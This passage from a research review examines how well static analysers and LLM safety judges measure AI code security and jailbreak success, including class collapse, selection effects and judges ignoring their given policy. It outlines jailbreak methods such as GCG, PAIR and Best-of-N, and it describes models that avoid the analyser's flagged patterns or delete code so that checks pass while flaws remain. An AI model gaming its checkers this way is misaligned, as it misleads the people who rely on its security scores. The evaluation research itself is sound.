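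PromSec clearly improved the security of GPT-3.5-Turbo's code as measured by Bearer and Bandit, but worsened its results on the combined measure, which also requires the code to work. Most other combinations of model and method also showed no gain on the combined measure. CodeGuard+ did improve two models on BigCodeBench, but it had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its security instructions from the weaknesses the analysers had already found in the unaided model's code.

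One reason analysers stopped flagging some programs was that the vulnerable code had been deleted. When asked to create files containing random numbers, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. With CodeGuard+, it wrote only the import lines and the function's name, which left no vulnerability for an analyser to find. On its own, DeepSeek-Coder wrote working but flagged code for about 146 of the BigCodeBench tasks. With SVEN, 69 of these became unflagged programs that did not work. Dai and colleagues read the 69 programs and found that the vulnerable code was gone from about three quarters of them. With PromSec, it was gone from 92% of 63 programs.

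An empty function is safe, so an analyser is right to pass it, and even a perfectly sensitive one would do the same. The fall in the unsafe rate is therefore real but worthless. This problem is separate from the tools' misses and false alarms, and a combined measure can blur the two. Among the GPT-3.5-Turbo programs that passed their tests, the unflagged share rose from 63% to 77% with PromSec. PromSec may have made some working programs safer, or it may have broken the programs that contained risky code and left the ones that never needed such code. The totals don't show which happened.

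In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on another benchmark. CodeQL rated between 65% and 98% of the output secure, but only 3% to 13% passed tests of both function and security. They say CodeQL overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. However, between 37% and 60% of the output did not run, so the ratio mostly reflects a mix of broken code and missed flaws and can't be used to estimate CodeQL's sensitivity.

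A better estimate comes from Dai and colleagues, who checked a small sample of code written with SVEN by hand. They report 44 programs, though the published counts add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 2 of the 21 and raised no false alarms, for a J of 0.10. Bandit caught 3 with 2 false alarms, and Bearer caught 9 with 6. The two language models they tried as judges flagged too many safe programs. Qwen2.5-72B caught 20 of the vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe ones, including one for leaking secrets through a log when the program kept no log. Llama 3.3-70B flagged everything. These figures are rough because the sample is small (the 95% interval for CodeQL's sensitivity runs from about 1% to 30%), but none of the five tools had a J above 0.15.

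### A check with high agreement

Sun and colleagues got a very different result when they checked CodeQL by hand. They had used it to score the output in tests of model editing, which changes a small part of a model's internal weights to make it write safer code. They inspected 20 outputs that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. CodeQL was right on 37 of the 40, with one false alarm among the flags and two misses among the passes. Their example of a miss is a program that requests memory and uses it immediately, without checking that the request succeeded.

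They report a recall of 90.5%, from 19 of the 21 vulnerable outputs in the sample. That figure is too high for the full evaluation, because CodeQL had flagged half of the sample but flagged well under half of the code overall. Suppose it flagged 30%, which is typical of the unedited models on the main tests. If 95% of flags are right and 10% of passes are misses, as in the sample, then 28.5% + 7% = 35.5% of the output is vulnerable. CodeQL catches 28.5 of those 35.5 points, so its sensitivity is about 80%, and its false-alarm rate is about 2%. The estimate depends heavily on the two misses among the 20 passes in the sample. The true share of misses among passes could plausibly be as high as 32%, which would put the sensitivity near 56%. Even that is well above what the other studies found for CodeQL.

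### Why the studies differ

| Study and tool | Code | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, own rules | Eight languages, tasks drawn from the tool's own flags | 0.79 | about 0.02 |
| Sun and colleagues, CodeQL | Python, C and C++, completions of fixed scenarios | about 0.80 | about 0.02 |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | Python, after self-criticism | 0.34 | 0.11 |
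| Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | Python, after self-criticism | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Dai and colleagues, CodeQL | Python, after SVEN | 0.10 | 0 |

Programming language is probably not the main reason for the difference in scores, although the two low-scoring studies used only Python. The analyser that performed badly on partial code in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* also failed on memory errors typical of C, which some of Sun and colleagues' scenarios target.

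The fit between rules and tasks looks more important. Sun and colleagues gave the models code that was complete up to the risky step, discarded anything that would not compile, and ran queries specific to the weakness being tested. Of their 41 queries, 12 came from earlier benchmarks, whose creators had written them for particular scenarios and inspected them by hand. They reported one false alarm and one miss to the CodeQL team, which fixed both. CyberSecEval's tasks matched its rules even more closely. On BigCodeBench, where the tasks were not designed around any weakness, CodeQL flagged about 1% of GPT-4o's programs. A validation result therefore applies only to a tool used with the same rules and tasks, and it would be a mistake to cite the 37 out of 40 in support of CodeQL on a different benchmark.

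An analyser's measured accuracy also depends on how "vulnerable" is defined. Dai and colleagues count it as a miss that CodeQL passed a program that runs a user's script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run the user's script. A reviewer who thought the program did its task would have called CodeQL's result correct. Benchmarks that run real attacks avoid some of this disagreement, and static analysers do poorly on them too. On one such benchmark, BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

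Finally, both low-scoring studies checked code that had already been through a security measure, self-criticism in one and SVEN in the other. Such measures may remove the obvious flaws first and leave the ones that are hard for a tool to find. Neither study labelled the same model's code from before the measure was applied, so their data can't show whether the tools' sensitivity fell or was already that low.

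## Classifiers and language models judging harmful replies

When a model writes prose instead of code, an evaluator usually can't run an attack against the output or point to a faulty line. If someone asks how to steal payment-card data, the model might decline or explain how shoppers can protect their cards. It might write a story about a card thief, with or without a working method in it. It might also confidently give instructions that wouldn't work. A harm judge has to label each of these replies "safe" or "unsafe".

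### Where refusal ends and harm begins

Early studies of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal phrase, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). This method counts the advice on protecting cards as a successful attack, and it misses a reply that opens with an apology and then explains the theft.

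An LLM judge also needs a rule for replies that answer the opposite of the harmful request, such as advice on protecting cards. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had Claude Opus 5 grade 900 replies to jailbreak prompts. Counting such replies in this set as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

The story about the thief is a borderline case between evasion and compliance. A judge that classifies replies by their form will call it evasive even if a character explains the whole method. If the judge classifies by topic instead, it may flag the story even when it contains no method.

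A judge may mark a reply as harmful even though its instructions would fail. StrongREJECT, a judge designed for replies that only sound harmful, scores each non-refusal on how convincing and specific it is, but a made-up recipe can be both. The share of replies that don't refuse can also be much higher than the share that actually help. Bin Safi's data include 100 replies to encoded requests, of which the main grader marked 99 as non-refusals and none as compliance. The reported attack success rate would therefore be 99% if an evaluator counted non-refusals and zero if they counted compliance.

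Sometimes even a reply's content doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, describe a model that translated a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissing talk of its dangers. Their policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful, so they labelled the reply unsafe. One safety classifier agreed, but another judged it safe, as many people would.

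Published judges also define success differently. JailbreakRadar's judge can count a reply as a success if it gives only some of the requested information, or just expresses willingness to help, as long as it is relevant and adds something to the prompt. *JailMeter* (2026) requires the model to satisfy the malicious request as fully as it would a benign one. A partial answer could therefore be a success under one definition and a failure under the other, even if both judges apply their definitions correctly. Different definitions may also explain some of the disagreement between judges and human labels.

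### Good agreement and what it can hide

Judges often do well in validation studies. Mu compared six of them on two sets of replies with human labels. Five of the judges need an underlying language model, and Mu used the same one for each. The first set had 400 replies from four older models. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, agreed with the annotators on 88.3% of these replies, and StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, agreed on 92.3%. J, calculated from Mu's figures, is about 0.77 for HarmBench and 0.85 for JADES, compared with 0.10 to 0.24 for CodeQL and Semgrep in the two low-scoring studies of code.

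The same research team produced JADES and this first set of replies, which might have favoured JADES. But JADES also came first, with 95.2% agreement, on the second set, which came from the JailMeter team.

The second set contains 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and the annotators counted 73 as successful attacks. A tool that never flagged anything would agree with them 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge agreed 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of its flags were wrong.

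In a larger example, Yang and colleagues collected Chinese replies from four models to 8,877 adversarial prompts and ran seven safety classifiers on the replies. About 20% of the replies were unsafe by their reference labels. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
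| WildGuard | 82% | 23% | 3% | 0.20 | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 81% | 26% | 6% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82% | 43% | 8% | 0.35 | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 83% | 47% | 8% | 0.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 84% | 45% | 7% | 0.39 | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 64% | 12% | 0.51 | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 34% | 43% | 69% | −0.25 | 64% |

Apart from PolyGuard, the classifiers are within three points of one another on accuracy, but they would label from 7% to 23% of replies unsafe. WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard differ by less than a point on accuracy, but YuFeng-XGuard catches nearly three times as many unsafe replies. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them because four-fifths of the replies are safe.

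The classifiers' sensitivity also varies by attack. On two kinds of hidden-text prompt, no classifier caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe replies, and some caught about 1%. These two attacks also produced the highest rates of unsafe replies of the 21 that Yang and colleagues tried, averaging 91% and 70% across the four models. An evaluator relying on any of these classifiers would have badly underestimated how often both attacks succeeded.

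The reference labels are partly machine-made. Three strong language models labelled every reply, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and human experts checked between 20% and 80% of replies, depending on how much the models disagreed. The models and experts all applied an internal Chinese safety policy that the seven classifiers were not built for. Some of the "misses" in the table therefore probably reflect only a difference between the classifier's standard and the policy, as with the smoking translation.

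### Human labels for 6,642 flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) argues that the usual validations don't reflect how researchers use judges. Developers validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless replies. Researchers then apply it to replies distorted by an attack, from models new to the judge, on topics of varying difficulty.

To measure the effect, they drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and sent them to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used direct requests and four types of attack: optimised suffixes (GCG), GCG guided by a judge's feedback, automated rewriting (PAIR) and repeated sampling (Best-of-N). A trained version of StrongREJECT scored all the replies, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5.

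The labellers rated each reply from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. The scale measures compliance, so a reply with a method that would never work could still get a 5.

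The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies ("78%") and 5,205 harmless ones ("22%"), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are in the right order, because the paper also says that the number of replies falls with each successive rating. Ratings 1 and 2 must then cover at least two-fifths of the replies, so 78% cannot be harmful. People judged only about one in five of the replies flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmful, which is a harsher finding than the paper's description of a "relatively balanced" set suggests.

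Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. To compare accuracy across attacks and models, they used 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless within each combination of model and attack. Random guessing would get 50% right. On replies to direct requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. On a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these figures correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16. An attack's effect on accuracy depended on the target model, and replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

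The judges' accuracy also varied by topic. The paper gives their average accuracy over all 100 requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. On the 41 requests they handled best, it was 70%. Evaluators who keep only those 41 get more reliable verdicts but no longer measure replies to the other 59.

Changing the threshold would not have made the judges accurate. Given a random harmful reply and a random harmless one, a good judge should nearly always score the harmful one higher. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, and no threshold can separate harmful from harmless replies when their scores overlap so much.

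Adding more judges did not help much. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too, with accuracies as low as 17%.

These errors changed the ranking of attacks. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the expected share of false flags. The result is a lower bound because it does not add back successes the judge missed. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators normally count a request as a success if the judge flags any attempt, so even rare false alarms accumulate.

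The study's main limitation is that people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the number of harmful replies it missed is unknown. This selection also makes the task much harder for the other four judges, because it removes plain refusals, and the only harmless replies left are ones that a similar tool had wrongly flagged.

In an invented example, a first judge reviews 1,000 replies. It passes 800 harmless refusals and flags the other 200, of which 100 are harmful. A second judge also passes all the refusals. Among the 200 replies the first judge flagged, it catches 55 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 100 harmless ones.

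| | On the 200 flagged replies | On all 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The same judge is close to chance on one sample and over 90% accurate on the other. Such differences between samples may explain much of the spread in published figures for HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set and 82% of a sample in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), but on only about half of the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The "coin flip" of that title fairly describes how well these judges separate real successes from convincing failures, but it understates their accuracy across everything a model writes. Still, attacks and defences often differ mainly in the replies that are hard to classify, so a judge that is only good at recognising refusals may be of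 little use for comparing them.

### Graders that never find compliance

StrongREJECT's errors in that study were false alarms. Bin Safi found that small general-purpose models had the opposite problem of missing harmful replies. Researchers often use these models as graders because they run on a single graphics card, cost nothing per call and never change.

Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine families of attack and gave the resulting 900 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B (corpus A) and Gemma-3-12B (corpus B). Eight graders, all given the same instructions, sorted the replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the reference grader, with each label decided by the majority of three attempts, though Bin Safi does not treat these labels as ground truth.

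| Grader | Compliance, A | Non-refusal, A | Compliance, B | Agreement with reference, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 38.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 52.4% | 0.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% | 5.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 54.8% | 7.4% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% | 14.2% | (reference) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% | 19.9% | 84.4% |
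| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% | 18.2% | 87.3% |

On corpus A, the graders judged identical replies, but the highest compliance rate is nearly 25 times the lowest. They differ much less on the share of replies that were not refusals, where the highest rate is 1.6 times the lowest.

On corpus B, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no replies as compliance but still agreed with the reference labels 78.0% of the time. Labelling every reply as a refusal would have given 71.6% agreement, the share of refusals in the reference labels. Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference almost as often as Claude Opus 5 did, but applied the compliance label less than a third as often.

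Bin Safi calls this failure *class collapse*. The small graders put almost all compliant replies in the neighbouring category. Of the 152 replies on corpus A that the reference labelled compliant, Gemma-2-9B labelled 137 evasive, 14 compliant and one a refusal. A safety evaluation that used such a grader to count compliance would report a rate near zero for almost any model. It therefore could not detect whether a safety measure worked, and even a useless measure would appear completely successful.

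The likely cause is in the grading instructions. They describe evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play, general overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail, but they also tell the grader to judge substance over form. Some attacks are designed to elicit the harmful answer in those same forms. For requests framed as fiction, 26 replies on corpus A were compliant according to the reference. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B classified none of them as compliant, Llama-3.3-70B classified two correctly, and gpt-oss-20b classified all 26 correctly. The small graders seem to judge these replies by their fictional framing rather than their content. Bin Safi did not test this explanation by rewriting the instructions, and the result may not apply to graders with only two categories or to classifiers trained for the task.

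Printing the number of replies in each category can show that a grader is missing one, even without human labels. For example, a grader that reports 180 evasions and no compliance is worth checking. When there are several graders, Bin Safi uses a fixed rule. If one grader puts at least 10% of replies in a category, the rule flags any other grader that uses that category no more than a third as often.

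A revised version of the rule excludes graders that agree with the reference less often than a constant answer would, and bases the cut-off on the second-highest compliance count. On corpus A that count was 204, which gave a cut-off of 68. The rule flagged Llama-3.1-8B (9 replies judged compliant), Gemma-2-9B (15) and Qwen3-8B (64), but not Llama-3.3-70B (110). These precautions were necessary because another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, called 435 of the 900 replies compliant, and a cut-off based on its count would have flagged Llama-3.3-70B as well.

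The check has limits. Qwen3-8B was only four replies below the cut-off, so its failure is less clear than the other two. The rule also compares graders only with each other, so it cannot detect replies that all of them missed. It yields no verdict when few replies are compliant, as on a fourth corpus where no grader marked more than 8.6% of replies as compliant. This is a problem because a successful safety measure should make compliance rare.

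Human labels suggest that the low counts are wrong. Volunteers sorted 99 replies from corpus A and 89 from corpus B without knowing the purpose of the study. Bin Safi had oversampled the rarer categories, so after reweighting, the samples are only as informative as random samples of 59 and 33 replies. The estimated compliance rates were 27.1% on corpus A (95% interval, 22.0% to 32.2%) and 28.2% on corpus B (18.8% to 40.8%).

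These estimates are well above zero but too rough to show which of the larger graders is best. Part of the gap between the volunteers and the larger graders may exist because the volunteers answered a broader question. They were told to count a reply if it gave the person what they had asked for, even briefly, while the graders checked for specific and actionable help. The volunteers agreed with fewer than half of Gemini's "evasive" labels.

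### Judges that ignore the policy they receive

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator's published grading instructions describe what the judge measured. They changed the safety policy and counted how many verdicts changed. They used 13 judges, including three safety classifiers, mostly to assess users' prompts, but they report similar results for models' replies.

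Removing the policy made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy. The judges may have learned a similar policy in training, which would explain this result, so Alloula and colleagues tried two policies that differed from the original. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for help resources. On a set of prompts in four languages, following the new policies would have meant changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

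The judges can follow unusual instructions in other settings. Under an absurd policy that counted only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified every example correctly. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the prompts into "1" and "2" by the same criteria, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. So the judges seem to understand the new definitions but fall back on what they learned in training when the task is about safety.

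A judge that applies its own standard of harm instead of the one in its instructions can hide a real improvement. If a developer trains the model behind a children's service to avoid all sexual content, a judge that considers mild sexual content acceptable will report little change, because it would have passed most of that content before the training. The wording of the instructions still matters. Bin Safi added two passages to the grading instructions because graders had been labelling coherent evasions as gibberish. A judge may follow a clarification like this and still ignore a change in what counts as harmful.

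### Better judges and the choice between them

Larger models and models that reason before answering did much better in Bin Safi's tests. Of the 152 replies in corpus A with a compliant reference label, gpt-oss-20b labelled 151 compliant and gpt-oss-120b labelled 149. gpt-oss-20b also labelled 72 other replies compliant, but at least one other large grader agreed with 94% of all its compliance labels, so this was not simply overflagging. Excluding the three small graders reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest compliance rates on corpus A from nearly 25 to 2.

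Reasoning may matter more than size here, since gpt-oss-20b did about as well as a model with more than five times as many parameters. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, compared 11 judges and found that larger ones were not consistently more robust to superficial features such as apologetic wording. They also point out that validation against human labels can miss this weakness. If 80% of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree closely with people just by detecting apologies.

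Even good graders can differ twofold, which matters when comparing results from different studies. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examined Garak, a widely used program for testing models against attacks, and found that its vulnerability scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. *Your Judge Is a Confound* (2026), by Tamsal and Rusert, studied fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose. According to Bin Safi's summary, it found that the choice of judge inflated the measured change in safety about threefold.

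Two judges with stable error rates could give estimates of the change that differ threefold, for example if their J values were 0.25 and 0.75, but both estimates would be too low. A judge can overstate the change only if its error rates differ between the original and the fine-tuned model. This is plausible, because fine-tuning can alter a model's style as well as its willingness to help.

Using several judges gives some protection against the errors of any one judge. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess each request and commit to a decision before replying. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, one version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average safe rate under multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4%. The judges' verdicts on individual replies were only moderately correlated, but the method beat rival defences under all six judges, so its lead is unlikely to come from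 one judge's quirks. This is still weaker evidence than six independent checks would give, because judges can share blind spots, as Schwinn and colleagues found.

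## When a safety measure changes the tool's errors

A safety measure can change the error rates of the analyser that scores it. If the measure uses the analyser's warnings as feedback, the model may avoid what the tool detects instead of what is unsafe. The measure may also change the style of the outputs or break them, and the tool may then misclassify them more or less often. If a measure or an attack produces many outputs and keeps those with a particular verdict, it also keeps the outputs that received that verdict by mistake.

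### Feedback from the tool that keeps the score

In this invented example, both lines of Python pass the text in `command` to a shell, the program that runs typed commands:

```python
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", command])
```

If a website visitor supplies the text, either line lets them run anything on the server. A rule that looks for `shell=True` flags only the first line. If a model responds to the warning by switching to the second line, the rule no longer flags the code, but the vulnerability remains.

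If a safety measure leads a model to write code that avoids an analyser's warning but is still vulnerable, an evaluator who scores the code with the same rule will count the change as an improvement. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a model with a penalty for warnings from Bandit, and its main security measure is the share of programs that pass Bandit. PromSec revises code until Bandit finds nothing, so a Bandit score for its output mostly shows whether the revision loop finished.

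Lunghi and colleagues designed their study of analyser guidance to avoid this circularity. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In the Steering strategy, Semgrep checks the program after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second strategy, Comment, puts the warning into the code as a comment. The older method FDSP waits for a finished program, then has the model propose and apply fixes until the analyser reports nothing. The researchers ran FDSP once with Bandit's warnings and once with Semgrep's. They also tested PromSec and, as a control, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser.

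Each of the three Python benchmarks has its own security check, separate from the guiding tools. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. The 84 tasks from BaxBench test programs with real attacks. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and an LLM judge decides whether each program contains an exploitable flaw.

Before adding any guidance, the researchers compared the flags from Semgrep and Bandit with the results of these checks on the working programs. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report for DeepSeek. On RiskyPy, for example, the tools flagged 90 of the 96 insecure working programs and 99 of the 115 secure ones.

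| DeepSeek's working programs | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs (three runs) | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Insecure, by the benchmark's check | 62% | 41% | 45% |
| Flagged | 3% | 34% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 36% | 86% |
| Youden's J | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Sensitivity ranges from 4% to 94%, but J is close to zero on all three benchmarks. The tools flag almost nothing on SecEvalPlus and almost everything on RiskyPy, and the flags don't separate secure programs from insecure ones on either benchmark. For the Qwen models, J is between −0.02 and 0.11, excluding one case with only 12 programs. Sensitivity on RiskyPy is high for every model (80% to 94%) because its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution to it. This selection guarantees many flags whether or not the code is dangerous.

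### Two measures of the same gain

Lunghi and colleagues scored every strategy on the share of tasks that ended in a working program with no flags, and on the share that ended in a working program that the benchmark's own check rated secure. Both measures require the program to work, so any difference between them comes from the security verdicts. These are some of the results on RiskyPy:

| Model and strategy | Working and unflagged | Working and rated secure |
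|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Steering | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek, FDSP (Bandit) | 10.0% → 53.9% | 52.5% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek, Comment | 10.0% → 22.4% | 52.5% → 45.7% |
| DeepSeek, Self-Refine | 10.0% → 26.5% | 52.5% → 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Steering | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Steering | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

Steering improves DeepSeek by 47 points on the analysers' measure and by 12 on the judge's. For both Qwen models, the two measures move in opposite directions. The analysers also distort the comparison between strategies. Steering is far better than Self-Refine on their measure, but the two are within a point of each other on the judge's.

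Steering's result on DeepSeek could not have occurred if the tool's error rates had stayed the same. The share of working programs that the tool flagged fell from 90% to 31%, a drop of 59 points. With J at 0.08 and 45% of programs insecure, removing every insecure program would have lowered the flagged share by only 3.5 points. By the judge's labels, the share of insecure programs fell from 45% to 22%, which accounts for about 2 points. In the decomposition given earlier, the other 57 points come from changes in the tool's error rates.

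The published totals also show that most of the change came from fewer false alarms. After Steering, working but flagged programs made up 25.1% of tasks, and working programs that the judge rated secure made up 64.4%. Even if every remaining flag were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 39%, down from 86%. So at least 37 of the 59 points come from secure programs that no longer triggered a warning. The totals don't show what happened to sensitivity, since they are compatible with the tools catching all of the remaining insecure programs or none.

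Lunghi and colleagues suggest that working against an analyser can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. Their case-by-case count indicates that this was the smaller effect. On RiskyPy, in 9% to 12% of the cases where a rule had interrupted Steering, the warning disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. This is an upper limit on concealment, because the remaining flaw might have had nothing to do with the warning. Most of the reported gain seems to have come from the model no longer writing harmless code that the analysers flag.

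Some of the fixes were real. Semgrep warns about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. That warning interrupted DeepSeek in 33 cases. In 21 of them, a secure, working program replaced an insecure one, and none of the 33 ended with a broken program. The same warning interrupted Qwen2.5-72B in 63 cases, leading to 2 fixes and 23 broken programs.

The count of 12 significant gains on the analysers' measure against 2 on the judge's is correct for the strategies it covers, which are both versions of FDSP, Comment and Steering, each tested on three models. It leaves out PromSec, which also relies on Bandit. Including PromSec makes the counts 12 of 15 and 2 of 15, and PromSec made both Qwen models significantly worse on both measures. Counting significant results can also mislead, because with only 73 tasks a real effect may not reach significance. FDSP with Semgrep raised DeepSeek's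 score on the judge's measure by 9.1 points, which was not significant but may well be real. The direction of the estimates is more informative. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, the judge's measure fell while the analysers' rose, though none of the seven falls was individually significant.

The judge is a language model, GPT-5.1, so RiskyPy replaces one fallible analyser with another. To validate it, two software engineers labelled 50 programs. They agreed with each other on 33 of them (Cohen's kappa 0.361), and one rated 30 programs secure while the other rated 17. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other, and it matched them on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed. A check like this can't show much better agreement when experts differ over what counts as secure. But the 50 programs were a random mix, too few to compare the judge's errors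 with and without guidance. The 12-point gain could therefore also include some differential error, although it is better evidence than the 47-point gain because nothing in Steering was tuned to satisfy the judge.

### Scoring with a second analyser

An easier precaution is to take feedback from one static analyser and score with another. Shi and Zhang (2025) did this in *RESCUE* when they tested Codexity, a method that revises code after each scan. They used Semgrep for the feedback because CodeQL did the scoring. Codexity raised the share of programs that passed CodeQL by 5 to 8 percentage points on all six models they tried. The share that passed both CodeQL and the functional tests fell on five models and rose by 0.2 points on the sixth.

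A second analyser gives limited protection because these tools check for many of the same problems. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, and that flags from both fell together on RiskyPy whichever tool gave the guidance. If a model has learned to avoid `eval`, neither tool will flag its code for that pattern.

### Broken programs and changed style

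Guidance improved scores on BaxBench mostly by stopping programs from working. The benchmark's specification requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means accepting connections from outside its container. One Semgrep rule warns against this setting. The prompt told the models to put the task first if a recommendation conflicted with it, but they removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided program had worked.

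| DeepSeek on BaxBench | No guidance | Steering | FDSP (Bandit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 34.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Successfully attacked | 32.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% | 2.4% |
| Working and unflagged | 43.3% | 44.8% | 2.0% |
| Working and not successfully attacked | 38.9% | 28.6% | 2.4% |

Steering removed nine-tenths of the flags, but the share of programs that both worked and were unflagged barely changed. Attacks succeeded less often because some servers no longer accepted connections, and they never succeeded under FDSP because almost nothing ran. A real exploit is usually better evidence than a pattern match, but these attack results were also misleading because unreachable servers counted as safe. The problem is visible only when programs are also required to work.

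In their audit, Tessa and colleagues added misleading comments or useless code to the inputs for PromSec, expecting the code it produced to be less secure. Bandit's score instead rose under all nine changes, from 88% to between 90% and 98%, even when the added comments were instructions to skip certificate checks. On a separate benchmark with unit tests, they reversed the security advice in the prompts, so that "validate inputs" became an instruction to disable validation. The share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, but the share that passed the tests of function and security fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and the share that did not work rose from 60.0% to 70.8%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing inputs set off more rounds of repair. Extra rounds give the method more chances to satisfy Bandit, and apparently also to break the program.

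This can happen even when a method does not use the scoring tool as feedback. INDICT has models criticise each other's code on safety and helpfulness, with help from outside tools. For all six models in Shi and Zhang's tests, it raised the share of code that passed CodeQL but lowered the share that was both secure and working. For DeepSeek-V3, the first share rose from 71.4% to 85.6% and the second fell from 64.6% to 29.6%.

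When the tool judges text, a change of tone can be enough to change its errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a result by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted some judges' preferences by up to 98%. Safety training often teaches models to apologise. A judge with this weakness would give credit for the apology even if the rest of the reply were as harmful as before.

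Errors in the other direction can hide a real improvement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models that answer harmful requests with deceptive replies that only sound harmful. If a judge flags those replies, a model that has become useless to an attacker will appear no safer than before. A defence called Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that such text would also make judges less accurate, but they did not test any defences.

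### Selection and the accumulation of false alarms

Rare false alarms add up quickly when a single flag among many attempts counts as a success, as it does for Best-of-N attacks. Suppose every reply is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them. If its errors are independent, an evaluator who samples 100 replies has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of recording a successful attack that never happened.

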